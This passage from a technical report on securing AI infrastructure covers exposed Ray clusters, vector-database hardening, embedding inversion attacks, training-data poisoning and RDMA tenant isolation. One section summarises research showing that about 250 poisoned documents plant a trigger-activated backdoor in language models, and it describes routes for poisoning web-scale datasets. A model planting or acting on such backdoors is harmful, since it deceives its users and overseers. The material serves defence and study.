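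There is better evidence for the campaigns than for the number of exposed servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz give that number as both "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000," but also call it a tenfold increase over an earlier figure of a few thousand, which would give only tens of thousands. They do not say how many of the servers are decoys, and some researchers may have set up new decoys because of the first campaign.

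Anyscale added a login to Ray 2.52.0 that uses a secret token shared by every machine and user of a cluster. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it "opt-out," but users had to switch it on. The vulnerability research company VulnCheck registered the fact that the login was off by default as a new flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE program's dispute process led VulnCheck to withdraw the entry within a week because it was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the older entry. This outcome supported Anyscale's definition of a vulnerability but did not settle whether the default was wise.

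Another flaw weakened the argument for relying on the network alone, because a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the developer's computer, even behind a company firewall. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Ray 2.52.0 had already fixed the flaw, and Saglam (2026) notes in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a token would also have stopped the attack.

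Anyscale is right that a token cannot replace isolation, because anyone who holds it can still run any code. But a required token would have blocked the unauthenticated job submissions behind both ShadowRay campaigns, and Anyscale has since moved toward its critics' position. pepy.tech's *ray* dates version 2.59 to October 2, 2026. According to Ray's documentation, this version turns token login on by default for some single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 extends it to all clusters. In 2.59, one common way of starting a cluster still leaves it open, with only a warning, if no token exists. The tokens never expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Anyscale also offers a free tool that tests from outside whether a cluster's ports are open.

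### Protecting vector databases and training data

**Authentication.** Chroma does not require a login by default, according to its documentation, as quoted by UpGuard. Orca reports that many vector databases ship this way because they were designed for quick experiments, though Chroma, Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate all offer a login. Elasticsearch, an older search database, also once left authentication to the applications in front of it, but changed this after frequent leaks.

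A database such as Chroma or Milvus should have no public address, and network rules should admit only the application servers that use it, on only the ports they need. A login is not enough because it can fail or cover only part of the product. The Chroma flaw takes effect before the server authenticates the request. Before versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, Milvus exposed its full API without a login on a second port intended for management, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026). An operator who had set a password on the main port could have missed this.

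A chatbot that looks up documents needs to read the database but not change it, so a separate loading job should hold the only credentials that can write. UpGuard showed the danger of open write access by adding misleading documents to a test database and deleting correct ones. The same division suits training data, where the training job reads an approved version and the job that prepares new data can add versions but not overwrite old ones. Data stores should not rely on Ray's single shared token, because it cannot distinguish jobs that read from jobs that write.

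The weakest way to separate tenants is to put every customer's documents in one collection and rely on the application to filter each search, because one missing filter exposes everyone's data. Giving each customer a separate collection and credentials lets the database enforce the separation. Also encrypting each customer's data with its own key lets the operator make a departing customer's data unreadable, even in old backups, by destroying the key. Thousands of small collections and keys take more work to manage, so a provider may reserve them for customers with sensitive data.

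**Encryption at rest** protects data on lost disks and in stolen backups, but not in an open database, which decrypts its contents for anyone who queries it. It should cover embeddings as well as documents, since attackers can sometimes recover text from embeddings and many vector databases store the original text beside them. Orca advises removing passwords and personal details before documents enter the database, which limits the damage if every other measure fails.

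**Query logs** should record who made each query, which collection they used and how many entries they received. A chatbot usually fetches a few entries at a time, so a client that lists every collection and reads each one to the end stands out. The logs should be stored on a separate system so that an intruder who controls the database cannot erase them. They also need protection because users' questions may be as sensitive as the documents.

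**Backups** have to go back further than the time it takes to notice tampering, or every copy may contain the altered data. An operator can rebuild a vector database from its source documents, but recomputing millions of embeddings may take many GPU-hours. If full copies of a large training set cost too much, the operator can back up only the irreplaceable parts, along with the code that prepares the data and a list of file hashes. The operator should regularly test the backups by restoring a sample to a separate machine, comparing the hashes and running a few known queries.

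## Experiments on stored data: what embeddings reveal and how datasets are altered

How much protection stored data needs depends on what an attacker could do with it. Researchers have tested this in two kinds of laboratory experiment. In one, they try to reconstruct known texts from their embeddings and count how many they recover. In the other, they alter training data and see how the trained model behaves. These experiments show that an attack works under certain conditions, but not how often real attackers use it.

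### Searching by meaning

An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers of fixed length, such as 768 or 1,536. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose a simpler model uses only two numbers, and a company's database holds three documents. An employee searches for "I can't log in," which the model converts to (0.6, 0.8).

| Document | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
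|---|---|---|
| Resetting your password | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| Setting up a new laptop | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Canteen menu | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 |

The database multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and returns the document with the highest score. It can do this without storing any of the text.

Reconstructing text from embeddings matters most when an intruder can get the embeddings but not the text. If a database stores both, as many do, the intruder can simply read the text. Embeddings seem harmless on their own because nobody can read a text by looking at 768 decimals. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that embeddings keep the meaning of a text but discard its wording. A company that believes this might delete customers' messages to comply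 with a privacy policy but keep the embeddings, or send embeddings to an outside database provider while keeping the documents on its own servers.

### Reconstructing the text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that short texts can be recovered from their embeddings. Their program, vec2text, first guesses the text behind a stolen embedding. It then embeds the guess with the same model and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A language model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times. In one example, the first guess gave an artist's birthplace as Erlangen and his birth year as 1974. By the fourth round, the program had the whole sentence right, including the correct birthplace, Ebingen, and the correct year, 1954.

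The attacker must be able to send texts to the same embedding model, which anyone can do with a commercial one. They also need to train vec2text on millions of ordinary passages. Training their slowest model took Morris and colleagues about two days on four GPUs.

Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, vec2text recovered 60.9 percent of passages of about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only 8 percent of those of about 81 tokens. Exact recovery rates understate the harm because a partly recovered text can still reveal names. From 32-token clinical notes with invented patient names, vec2text recovered 89 percent of full names but only 26 percent of whole notes. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction, obtained similar results after one round of correction, with a word-overlap score of 79 out of 100 on one model,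 compared with 80 in the original.

*Rep2Text* (2025) studied a related problem, reconstructing text from a single internal state of a language model. Word overlap with the original fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 for 128-token texts and then stayed level, but much of the topic could still be recovered at 256 tokens. An embedding of a long passage may therefore reveal its subject more readily than its wording. Short texts, such as names, search queries and brief support messages, are more exposed.

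Later attacks need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier methods trained on 100,000 to 5 million samples, while its own method works with a few. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) does not require training a separate program for each embedding model, but it recovers the main meaning better than the exact words. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares attacks of this type and finds that all need either access to the embedding model or some leaked text-embedding pairs.

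Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed without either. Different embedding models give the same text very different numbers, but they tend to arrange meanings in a similar pattern. The researchers' program, vec2vec, uses this pattern to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. It learns from two collections of embeddings that come from different texts, and it has to meet three conditions:

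- The translated embeddings look like ones the known model would produce.
- Translating an embedding there and back returns it to where it started.
- Texts that were close together before translation remain close together.

An attacker can then apply an ordinary reconstruction method to the translated embeddings. In tests on 50 corporate emails, this revealed some information about up to 80 percent of them, depending on the pair of models. The scoring was lenient, since another AI model counted any reconstruction that revealed something about the email. One email about an expense report awaiting approval was reconstructed as a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement."

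The method also needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, vec2vec matched 92 percent of texts correctly after training on a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81 percent with 50,000, and only 1 percent with 10,000. A small database whose embedding model is secret is therefore much harder to attack this way.

### Results from 2026

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on newer commercial embedding models, using 800 texts in each of five categories and at most five rounds of correction. Each text had 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a search query. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small leaked the most in every category. From its embeddings, vec2text exactly recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions and 47.4 percent of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. Repeated phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health texts easier to recover, so the higher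 figure does not apply to medical records.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, attacked a system that searches pictures of documents. The system divides each page into small squares and stores an embedding of 320 numbers for each one. An average page has 1,241 embeddings, or nearly 400,000 numbers, compared with about a thousand numbers for a passage in a text database.

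The attack started with only the stored embeddings and some publicly available models. It identified the right embedding model out of 13 every time, worked out the page's shape, and used an image generator to redraw the page. The redrawn pages contained 47 percent of the original words. When the researchers used a redrawn page as a search query, the original came up first among 19,252 pages 98.4 percent of the time.

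Some of the recovered words are vocabulary that similar documents share, since returning the most similar training page recovered 23 percent of the words. The amount leaked can also depend heavily on the model. With a second search system, the redrawn pages still retrieved their originals 70.2 percent of the time but contained only 7.9 percent of the words.

| Experiment | Material | What the attacker had besides the embeddings | Best recovery |
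|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 32-token Wikipedia passages | Access to the embedding model | 92 percent exact |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages of about 81 tokens | Access to the embedding model | 8 percent exact |
| Jha and colleagues | 50 corporate emails | A different embedding model | Some information from 80 percent |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Texts of 60 to 80 characters | Access to the embedding model | 47.4 percent exact |
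| Liu and colleagues | 2,000 document pages | Public embedding models | 47 percent of words |

### Defences and what they cost

Encryption at rest does not stop these attacks on a running database. The database needs unencrypted embeddings to compare them with a query, so it decrypts the index as it loads it into memory. An intruder who can read that memory gets the unencrypted embeddings.

The owner can add noise to an embedding by changing every number slightly at random. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of noise made search results about 2 percent worse and cut one measure of reconstruction quality to 13 percent of its original value. Ten times as much noise made search useless.

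That result assumed an attacker who ignored the noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a program to remove part of the noise before reconstructing the text. On 32-token texts, the reconstructions had a word-overlap score of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for embeddings without noise and 0.58 for a standard attack trained on noisy embeddings. An attacker can estimate the noise level by submitting the same text about ten times and measuring how much the returned embeddings vary. Light noise therefore gives little protection against an attacker who expects it.

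**Distance-preserving encryption** disguises embeddings while preserving the distances between them well enough for search to work. A simple version, one of the defences described in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), multiplies every embedding by a secret number. But if the original embeddings all have the same length, as they often do, an attacker can undo this by scaling them back to that length.

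Stronger versions also add secret noise. The server can still determine which of two documents is closer to a query unless the distances are nearly equal, so it occasionally ranks documents in the wrong order. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) describes a version that keeps the order of distances between queries and documents but not the order of distances between documents. This makes it harder for the server to group related documents by comparing their stored embeddings.

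The server can also learn about records from which ones it returns together. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, recorded only the ID numbers of the results for each encrypted query. Records that often appear in the same results probably concern the same subject. An attacker who already knew the categories of 1 percent of the records could infer the rest with an average accuracy of 84.3 percent on one dataset, but only 27.8 percent on another. In a hospital database, this could reveal that a record concerns heart disease, but not the record's text.

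A database can search embeddings inside a **trusted execution environment**, a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. It decrypts the embeddings there and searches them normally, so the results are just as accurate. The search is slower because the hardware has to encrypt memory and check what enters and leaves. The slowdown depends on the processor and on whether the whole index fits in the protected area. If a server outside that area fetches the matching documents, its operator can still see which records appear together.

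**Fully encrypted search.** Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It need not make the results less accurate, but it is very slow. An ordinary index saves time by skipping most of the database, but an encrypted search generally has to process every entry, because skipping some would reveal which ones are irrelevant. With 10 million embeddings of 768 numbers, one query needs about 7.7 billion multiplications. An ordinary index that examined 5,000 entries would need 3.8 million, about 2,000 times fewer, and each would be far faster. Zhang and colleagues also list extra computation and communication among the drawbacks of hiding which records a query retrieves.

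For the picture-based system, Liu and colleagues tested two less demanding measures. Storing a page's embeddings in random order did not affect search, but another program could restore enough of the order that 93.5 percent of redrawn pages could be matched to their originals. Merging similar embeddings worked better, reducing the recovered words to about 8 percent while keeping 97.8 to 99.2 percent of search quality. The researchers did not try to work out where the merged embeddings belonged on the page, so a better attack may exist.

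A company that runs its own database will usually gain more from strict access control than from any of these methods. The methods are more useful when an outside provider runs the database and the company does not want to trust it with the contents. In that case, a trusted execution environment seems the most practical choice for a large index, because it preserves accuracy without the huge slowdown of fully encrypted search.

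### Permissions and approximate search

Most large vector databases use approximate search. The index links each embedding to some of its neighbors, and a search follows these links toward the query. It usually examines a small fraction of the database and occasionally misses a good match. Permissions complicate the search because the user may not be allowed to read the nearest documents.

The simplest method searches first, then removes documents the user may not read. Suppose a user may read 1 percent of a company's documents, spread evenly across subjects. Of the 100 nearest matches, one will remain on average, and sometimes none, even if the database holds other useful documents the user could read.

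Filtering first avoids this, but it can make a permitted document unreachable, because the index's path to it may run through forbidden documents that have been removed. If the user has access to only a few thousand documents, the database can compare the query with each one instead. A third method lets the search pass through forbidden documents but returns only permitted ones. This gives better results but takes longer when permitted documents are rare.

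Filtering can leak information even when it works correctly. If searches normally return ten results but a search about a possible merger returns two, the user can guess that eight hidden documents discuss the merger. The database could keep searching until it finds ten permitted documents, but the user might infer the same thing from the longer wait. Giving each customer a separate index prevents this leak between customers, so filters are needed only for permissions within each customer's organization.

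Some newer systems build the permissions into the embeddings. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) analyzed several of these in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*. One system adds extra numbers to each embedding, with a different secret pattern for each access policy. The patterns add M² to the similarity score of a query and a document if they have the same policy, and zero if they don't, where M is a strength the designer chooses.

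Ordinary similarity scores run from −1 to 1, so the lowest score for a permitted document is M² − 1 and the highest for a forbidden one is 1. If M² is greater than 2, every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one. This guarantees only the order, so a search for ten results under a policy that permits three documents would still return seven forbidden ones unless another check removed them.

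Nouyep and colleagues found that these systems kept policies apart well in ordinary searches but did not keep the embeddings secret. A user with a few hundred pairs of original and disguised embeddings could learn to recover the rest, then turn them into text using the attacks described earlier. With more effort, the user could also forge queries that the system would accept as authorized. These attacks assume that the user obtained pairs from someone else's policy with the database provider's help. Even without pairs, the disguised embeddings could reveal which documents shared a policy. Such a system can supplement separate indexes or filters but should not replace them.

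### Altering what a model learns

Someone who can write to a dataset can do damage without reading anything in it. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined what happens when a site's domain name expires. Anyone can then buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. Developers who download the dataset afterward get the buyer's images, even though the list is unchanged. The researchers looked for signs that someone was already doing this and found none.

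Gaining control of enough of a dataset for this attack often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance also describes a second method, which targets Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times twice a month, so an attacker who makes false edits just before then can get them into the copy before volunteers correct them. One analysis found that this could affect up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia.

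Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers can poison a language model without controlling a large share of its training data. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed in documents designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model sees a particular trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every model size tested.

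At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about 0.004 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.0001 percent of the largest. The team saw the same pattern when it added the documents during fine-tuning. The experiments don't show that 250 documents could plant every kind of harmful behavior, or that a backdoor would survive later safety training. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading models.

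This finding weakens the government advice, published five months earlier, to add more clean data so that it will "outnumber" a few poisoned examples. If the number an attacker needs stays about the same as the dataset grows, adding clean data will not help much.

### Keeping a dataset intact

The rest of the guidance is more useful, especially its advice on recording where data came from and preventing later changes. A company could apply it in this order:

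1. The person who compiles a dataset records a hash of every file at the time of collection. Anyone who downloads a file later computes its hash again and discards the file if the two differ.
2. New data goes into a quarantine area, separate storage that training jobs cannot read. The company checks it there for malware, duplicates, unusual patterns and false information.
3. Someone other than the person who collected the data approves it and signs that version of the dataset.
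4. The approved version moves to append-only storage, where people can add files but not change or delete existing ones. A correction becomes a new version, signed by whoever made it.
5. Before each training run, the system checks the signature. If the check fails, the run stops and the company looks for what changed.

The quarantine area and the second approver go slightly beyond the guidance, which recommends checking data before it enters the system and not storing suspicious data. Append-only storage needs an exception for legal deletion requests and outdated material. The company can record who approved each deletion and why.

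Keeping versions of a dataset lets a company investigate an attack after training. If a website turns out to have supplied poisoned data, the company can find every model that was trained on it and return to an earlier version. Storing many full copies would be expensive, so each version can instead be a signed list of hashes that points to shared files. At a gigabyte per second, one processor core would need more than 11 days to hash a petabyte, but 100 cores could do it in under three hours if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

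Hash checks would stop much of the expired-domain attack, because a replacement image has a different hash from the original. They would also reject images that a website had only resized, so the dataset would lose some harmless data.

Hashes and signatures can show whether a file has changed since it was hashed or signed, but not whether its original contents were true or safe. If an attacker buys a domain and puts a poisoned image there before the dataset's creator downloads it, the creator will hash the poisoned image, and every later check will pass.

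Data gathered directly from the web is the hardest to verify because there is no trusted original to compare it with. NSA and its partners suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control more of them. This works poorly for rare subjects that only a few sites cover. The guidance advises organizations that cannot check web data properly to avoid using it for now.

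Testing the finished model may also miss a backdoor, because the model can perform normally until its input contains the trigger, which the testers don't know. The guidance treats a sudden change in performance as a likely sign of an attack and a slow decline as a sign that the world has changed since training, but a backdoor might cause neither during testing. A company should therefore limit who can contribute data to sensitive stages such as fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough for people to review a larger share of the examples.

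Documents that a model looks up while answering need different treatment because they can change after training. Guo and Tomlinson include live databases among these sources, and a database's signature no longer matches once its contents change. The company can instead require each update to come from an authorized account, keep a history of changes and record which version of a document the model used for each answer.

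## Protocol analysis and lab tests: dividing the cluster's networks

A signed dataset is still exposed to every server that can connect to its storage. Network segmentation limits which servers can connect. Vendors describe how their products do this, and academic researchers have tested the underlying technology by looking for weaknesses in the protocols and then attacking real equipment in a laboratory. As with the experiments on stored data, a successful laboratory attack does not show how often attackers use it in practice, and some of the tested equipment was much slower than what GPU clusters use now.

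### Why a firewall does not fit inside the fabric

A firewall that inspected every packet could not keep up with a back-end fabric. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* gives each GPU its own link of 400 gigabits per second, so a firewall that inspected one terabit per second could handle only two and a half GPUs sending at full rate. A server with eight GPUs can send 3.2 terabits per second, and 128 such servers can send about 410 terabits per second.

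The traffic is also very sensitive to delay. An operation called an all-reduce gives every GPU the sum of all the GPUs' gradients. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring. With four GPUs, each divides its gradients into four parts and passes one part to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After three rounds, each GPU holds the total for one part, and three more rounds carry the totals to every GPU. Each GPU has then sent six quarters, or one and a half times the size of its gradients. With N GPUs the multiple is 2(N − 1)/N, which is almost two in a large cluster.

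If 512 GPUs in 64 servers form a ring, each part of the data crosses between servers more than 120 times in one all-reduce. Oracle puts the delay of an InfiniBand switch at about half a microsecond, so one switch per crossing adds about 60 microseconds. A firewall that took 50 microseconds per crossing would add 6 milliseconds, and a job may perform many all-reduces in each training step. Inspecting the packets would also reveal little, because they contain only numbers.

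A firewall on the server itself has a different problem, which comes from the way RDMA works:

1. A program registers part of its memory with the network card, which issues a remote key for that part.
2. The program sends the key and the memory address to its partner on another server, and both cards record the connection.
3. The partner's card sends packets that contain the connection number, a sequence number, the address and the key.
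4. The receiving card checks these numbers, then reads or writes the memory directly.

The operating system helps set up the connection but takes no part in the last two steps. These steps therefore bypass "all OS-residing security features," according to *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), an open RDMA design for programmable network cards. As a result, operators control which machines can exchange packets but do not inspect the contents.

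### How InfiniBand separates tenants

In InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, a program called the subnet manager controls the whole fabric. It discovers every card and switch and configures how they route traffic. It separates tenants with partition keys, 16-bit labels carried in each packet. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit gives the membership type. Full members can communicate with every member of their partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members.

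Oracle describes how it uses these keys for rented clusters:

1. At the factory, staff record the hardware identifier of every card and switch. Oracle uses these records to list every link that the finished fabric should contain.
2. When a customer creates a cluster, Oracle's control system gives it a partition key of its own.
3. As the control system assigns servers to the cluster, it sends the identifiers of their network cards to the subnet manager.
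4. The subnet manager writes the key into those cards and the switch ports they connect to.
5. The switch checks the key when a packet arrives from a server and again when it sends a packet out. It drops packets with the wrong key and reports them.
6. When the customer gives up a server, the control system removes its cards from the partition.

Every card also belongs to a default partition, through which the subnet manager controls it. Oracle makes customers' cards limited members of that partition, so they can use it to reach the subnet manager but not one another.

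Oracle found that a tenant with administrator rights can change a card's identifier and could copy another customer's. A subnet manager that detected the duplicate might disable both cards, cutting off the other customer. The list of links solves this because the subnet manager can use it to find which identifier is at the wrong port and shut down only that port. A list of allowed identifiers without their locations would not catch a copy.

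A tenant might also pose as the subnet manager. Management keys, which are 64-bit passwords, prevent this because a device ignores any attempt to change its settings without the right key. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand operators use a single management key for the whole fabric. Oracle gives each device its own key and changes the keys daily. The firmware on customers' cards also blocks the packets that configure the fabric, and Oracle locks this setting before handing over a server. Rate limits stop customers from flooding the subnet manager with the requests they are still allowed to make.

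Much of this depends on the card's firmware, which customers can replace only with signed versions. The switch's check is a second barrier in case the firmware fails. Oracle mentions testing the design in its own laboratory but publishes no results, so its account is better evidence of what a secure InfiniBand fabric needs than of how well this one withstands attack.

### Ethernet, NVLink and independent network cards

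Other clusters run RDMA over Ethernet (RoCE). On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server cannot access the fabric until it authenticates to the switch, which then assigns the server's port to the right customer's network.

From then on, VXLAN keeps the tenants' traffic separate. The switch wraps each packet in an outer packet labeled with the tenant's virtual network number, and the switch at the other end removes the wrapper and delivers the packet only within that network. Switches use the EVPN protocol to exchange information about which addresses belong to each virtual network and where to find them. Each tenant also has a separate routing table, so the switches have no route from one tenant's servers to another's. VXLAN's 24-bit numbers allow about 16 million networks, compared with about 32,000 partitions on InfiniBand, but neither VXLAN nor InfiniBand partitioning encrypts traffic.

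Access lists add finer rules. A switch compares each packet's addresses and port numbers with the list, which might let a tenant reach a storage server only on the port used for file access. The switch checks packets in hardware with almost no delay, but its memory holds a limited number of rules.

NVLink needs its own partitions when it connects GPUs in different servers, as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. NVLink traffic never reaches the Ethernet or InfiniBand switches, so the rules on those switches do not apply to it. The operator has to assign each tenant's GPUs to a separate NVLink partition. Even then, one tenant may be able to infer another's activity from timing, through a side channel.

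An operator therefore has to keep several sets of boundaries consistent. Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells software for this purpose, warns that changes take effect at different speeds on different networks, which briefly leaves the separation incomplete. It says that about 20 percent of manual changes made during operation had unintended effects on service. The paper does not explain how it arrived at this figure, and these effects were not necessarily data leaks.

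Data processing units (DPUs) are network cards with their own processor and operating system, and they can enforce rules that the server's administrator cannot change. Netris describes a mode for NVIDIA's DPUs in which nobody can manage the card through the server, so an intruder who takes over the server's operating system would still be subject to the operator's rules. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) moves the storage software onto such a card and presents two potential benefits, which are that the card could issue short-lived memory keys and keep tenants' connections apart. A DPU also has its own firmware, which the operator has to patch.

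Vendors disagree about whether tenants should share a server. Juniper describes a design that assigns individual GPUs in a server to different tenants "without compromising security or performance." NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* calls sharing a server "inherently less secure" and recommends one tenant per server where possible. Laboratory tests of RDMA support NVIDIA's advice.

### What the RDMA tests found

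*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined the protocols and network cards behind both InfiniBand and RoCE. In a talk, Taranov (2021) counted 10 vulnerabilities, 6 working attacks and 8 possible remedies. The most serious attacks exploit the numbers that a card checks before it allows access to memory. These numbers work almost like passwords but are easy to guess.

According to *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, the tested cards assigned connection numbers in order and generated memory keys in predictable patterns. An attacker could try all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequence numbers in 10 seconds against cards from Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, or 23 seconds against Broadcom's. The packets are also unencrypted, so anyone who can observe the link can read the numbers.

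An attacker on the fabric who has the right numbers could break connections and halt a job, or read or change another program's memory, which on a training cluster may hold weights or gradients. A compromised server could let another machine read its memory without leaving a record in the operating system's logs. One or two machines could also flood a card with requests, without guessing any numbers, and reduce other users' read speed to between an eighth and a tenth of normal.

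ReDMArk's method of forging packets required administrator rights. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an ordinary user on the same server as the victim could also forge packets. RDMA packets do not identify the connection that sent them, and none of the tested cards checked whether a new connection duplicated another user's. The receiving card therefore could not distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's.

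The team used this to read and alter data on remote disks. The attack worked below the file system, so file permissions gave no protection. IPsec, a standard for encrypting traffic between machines, would stop attackers on other machines, but not a user on the victim's own server, because that user's packets travel through the same encrypted link. The finding applies to servers where users share one physical network card without dividing it into virtual ones, which Taranov and colleagues say is common in private clusters.

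Virtual cards do not prevent tenants from slowing one another down. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) shows that one container can use up a shared card's internal resources and degrade service for the rest. *MTRDMA* (2026) measured a 94.5 percent performance loss for the victim of such an attack, and cut it to 0.08 percent by limiting how many connections and memory regions each tenant can create. The limits apply only when tenants create these resources, so they do not slow data transfers, and the system supports up to 256 tenants. But it runs as ordinary software on the server and assumes that the operator manages the tenants' environment, so a tenant with administrator rights could probably get around it.

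### What the fixes cost

Xing and colleagues put their defenses in the network switch. Their system, Bedrock, checks that each packet comes from the expected port, compares memory requests with an access list and records who read what. It blocked or recorded all nine kinds of attack they tested.

| Measurement | Change with Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Time per request, standard benchmark | 3.2 percent longer |
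| Requests per second, standard benchmark | 1.0 percent fewer |
| Time per request, data sizes from real services | 2.94 percent longer |
| Requests per second, data sizes from real services | 0.09 percent fewer |
| Time to open a connection | 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04 |

Throughput fell by up to 53 percent when the team ran the checks on a programmable network card instead of a switch. The access list was the most demanding part and could fill more than two-thirds of the switch's specialized memory for matching rules.

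These results are encouraging, but the servers had 25-gigabit network cards, a sixteenth of the speed of a GPU's link in Juniper's design. The standard benchmark also used requests of at most 4 kilobytes, a very different workload from an all-reduce. Bedrock relies on the network itself being secure, so it doesn't protect against someone who taps a cable. To address that, *sRDMA*, by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, proposes using programmable network cards to authenticate and encrypt the packets.

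### Vendors' claims beside the tests

NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* makes much stronger claims. It says that memory keys prevent unauthorized reads and writes "even in the face of an active attack," which is hard to reconcile with ReDMArk and NeVerMore. It also says that fixed hardware identifiers make spoofing "nearly impossible," but Oracle found that its tenants could change them. NVIDIA itself recommends a list of expected links to guard against spoofed devices.

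InfiniBand's keys do not encrypt data, according to NVIDIA's own explanation of them. Anyone who controls a switch can therefore read what passes through it. Yet NVIDIA described tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated" when it announced ready-made security profiles for InfiniBand.

The claim that partitions isolate tenants holds up better. To forge packets, an attacker must either reach the victim's card or share it, and a switch that drops packets from other partitions blocks the attempt before the card checks any memory key. The tests are therefore strong evidence against letting tenants share servers and against relying on memory keys within a partition, but much weaker evidence against using partitions to separate tenants who rent whole servers.

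That protection works only if the operator turns it on. NVIDIA's basic profile for multi-tenant clouds sets up partitions, but full management keys, allowed identifiers and rate limits come with a separate "secured" profile. NVIDIA acknowledges that customers underuse these features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet.

### The other networks

BMC flaws make the management network the most important one to close off. Administrators should reach it only through a hardened gateway that requires multi-factor authentication, records each session and runs nothing else. The switches should also block connections between BMCs, which don't need to communicate with each other, because an intruder who controls one could otherwise attack the rest. Netris notes that some operators give tenants access to this network. It is safer for tenants to send restart requests to the operator's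 control system, so that they never connect to a BMC themselves.

Storage needs similar limits, because many cluster file systems trust any machine that mounts them. The scheduler can mount just the directories a job needs, with datasets read-only and one checkpoint directory writable, and unmount them when the job ends. The storage servers have to enforce the same limits, since an intruder with administrator rights on a GPU server can bypass its settings. In Netris' design, shared storage has its own network, and each tenant gets routes to the storage addresses but not to other tenants.

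By default, Kubernetes lets every pod (a group of containers that run together) connect to every other pod. A network policy selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may make or accept. Operators usually start with a policy that denies all connections, then add exceptions. Policies have no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't support them. They also generally don't cover RDMA traffic, because most such software enforces policies in the operating system, which RDMA bypasses. Someone who controls Kubernetes itself can change the policies, so NVIDIA recommends a separate Kubernetes control system for each tenant.

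Supercomputing centers often cannot write firewall rules for individual programs, because their users keep writing new programs. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes a firewall at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that checks users instead. When a program opens a connection, the receiving server queries the sending server to find out which user owns the program. It accepts the connection if the same user owns both programs, or if the sender belongs to a project group that the receiving program is set to admit. The firewall checks only new connections, so the check does not delay later packets.

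The laboratory gives each server to one user at a time and lets people log in only to servers running their jobs. Users reach notebooks through a portal that authenticates them. The laboratory also hides each user's processes from other users, which protected it from a flaw in the scheduler Slurm before the flaw became public. Prout and colleagues draw on more than two decades of experience but report no attack tests. Most RDMA programs set up their transfers over an ordinary connection, which the firewall checks. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some use InfiniBand's own method and avoid the firewall, a gap that matters for GPU clusters.

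The cluster should block outbound traffic by default. GPU servers can get packages from an internal mirror and reach a short list of approved addresses through a proxy that logs each request. DNS lookups should also be restricted, because the malicious torchtriton package sent its stolen data inside DNS queries. An internal DNS server that resolves only approved names would have blocked that route. Capping the volume of outgoing data can also help protect model weights from theft.

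### A cluster of 128 servers with two tenants

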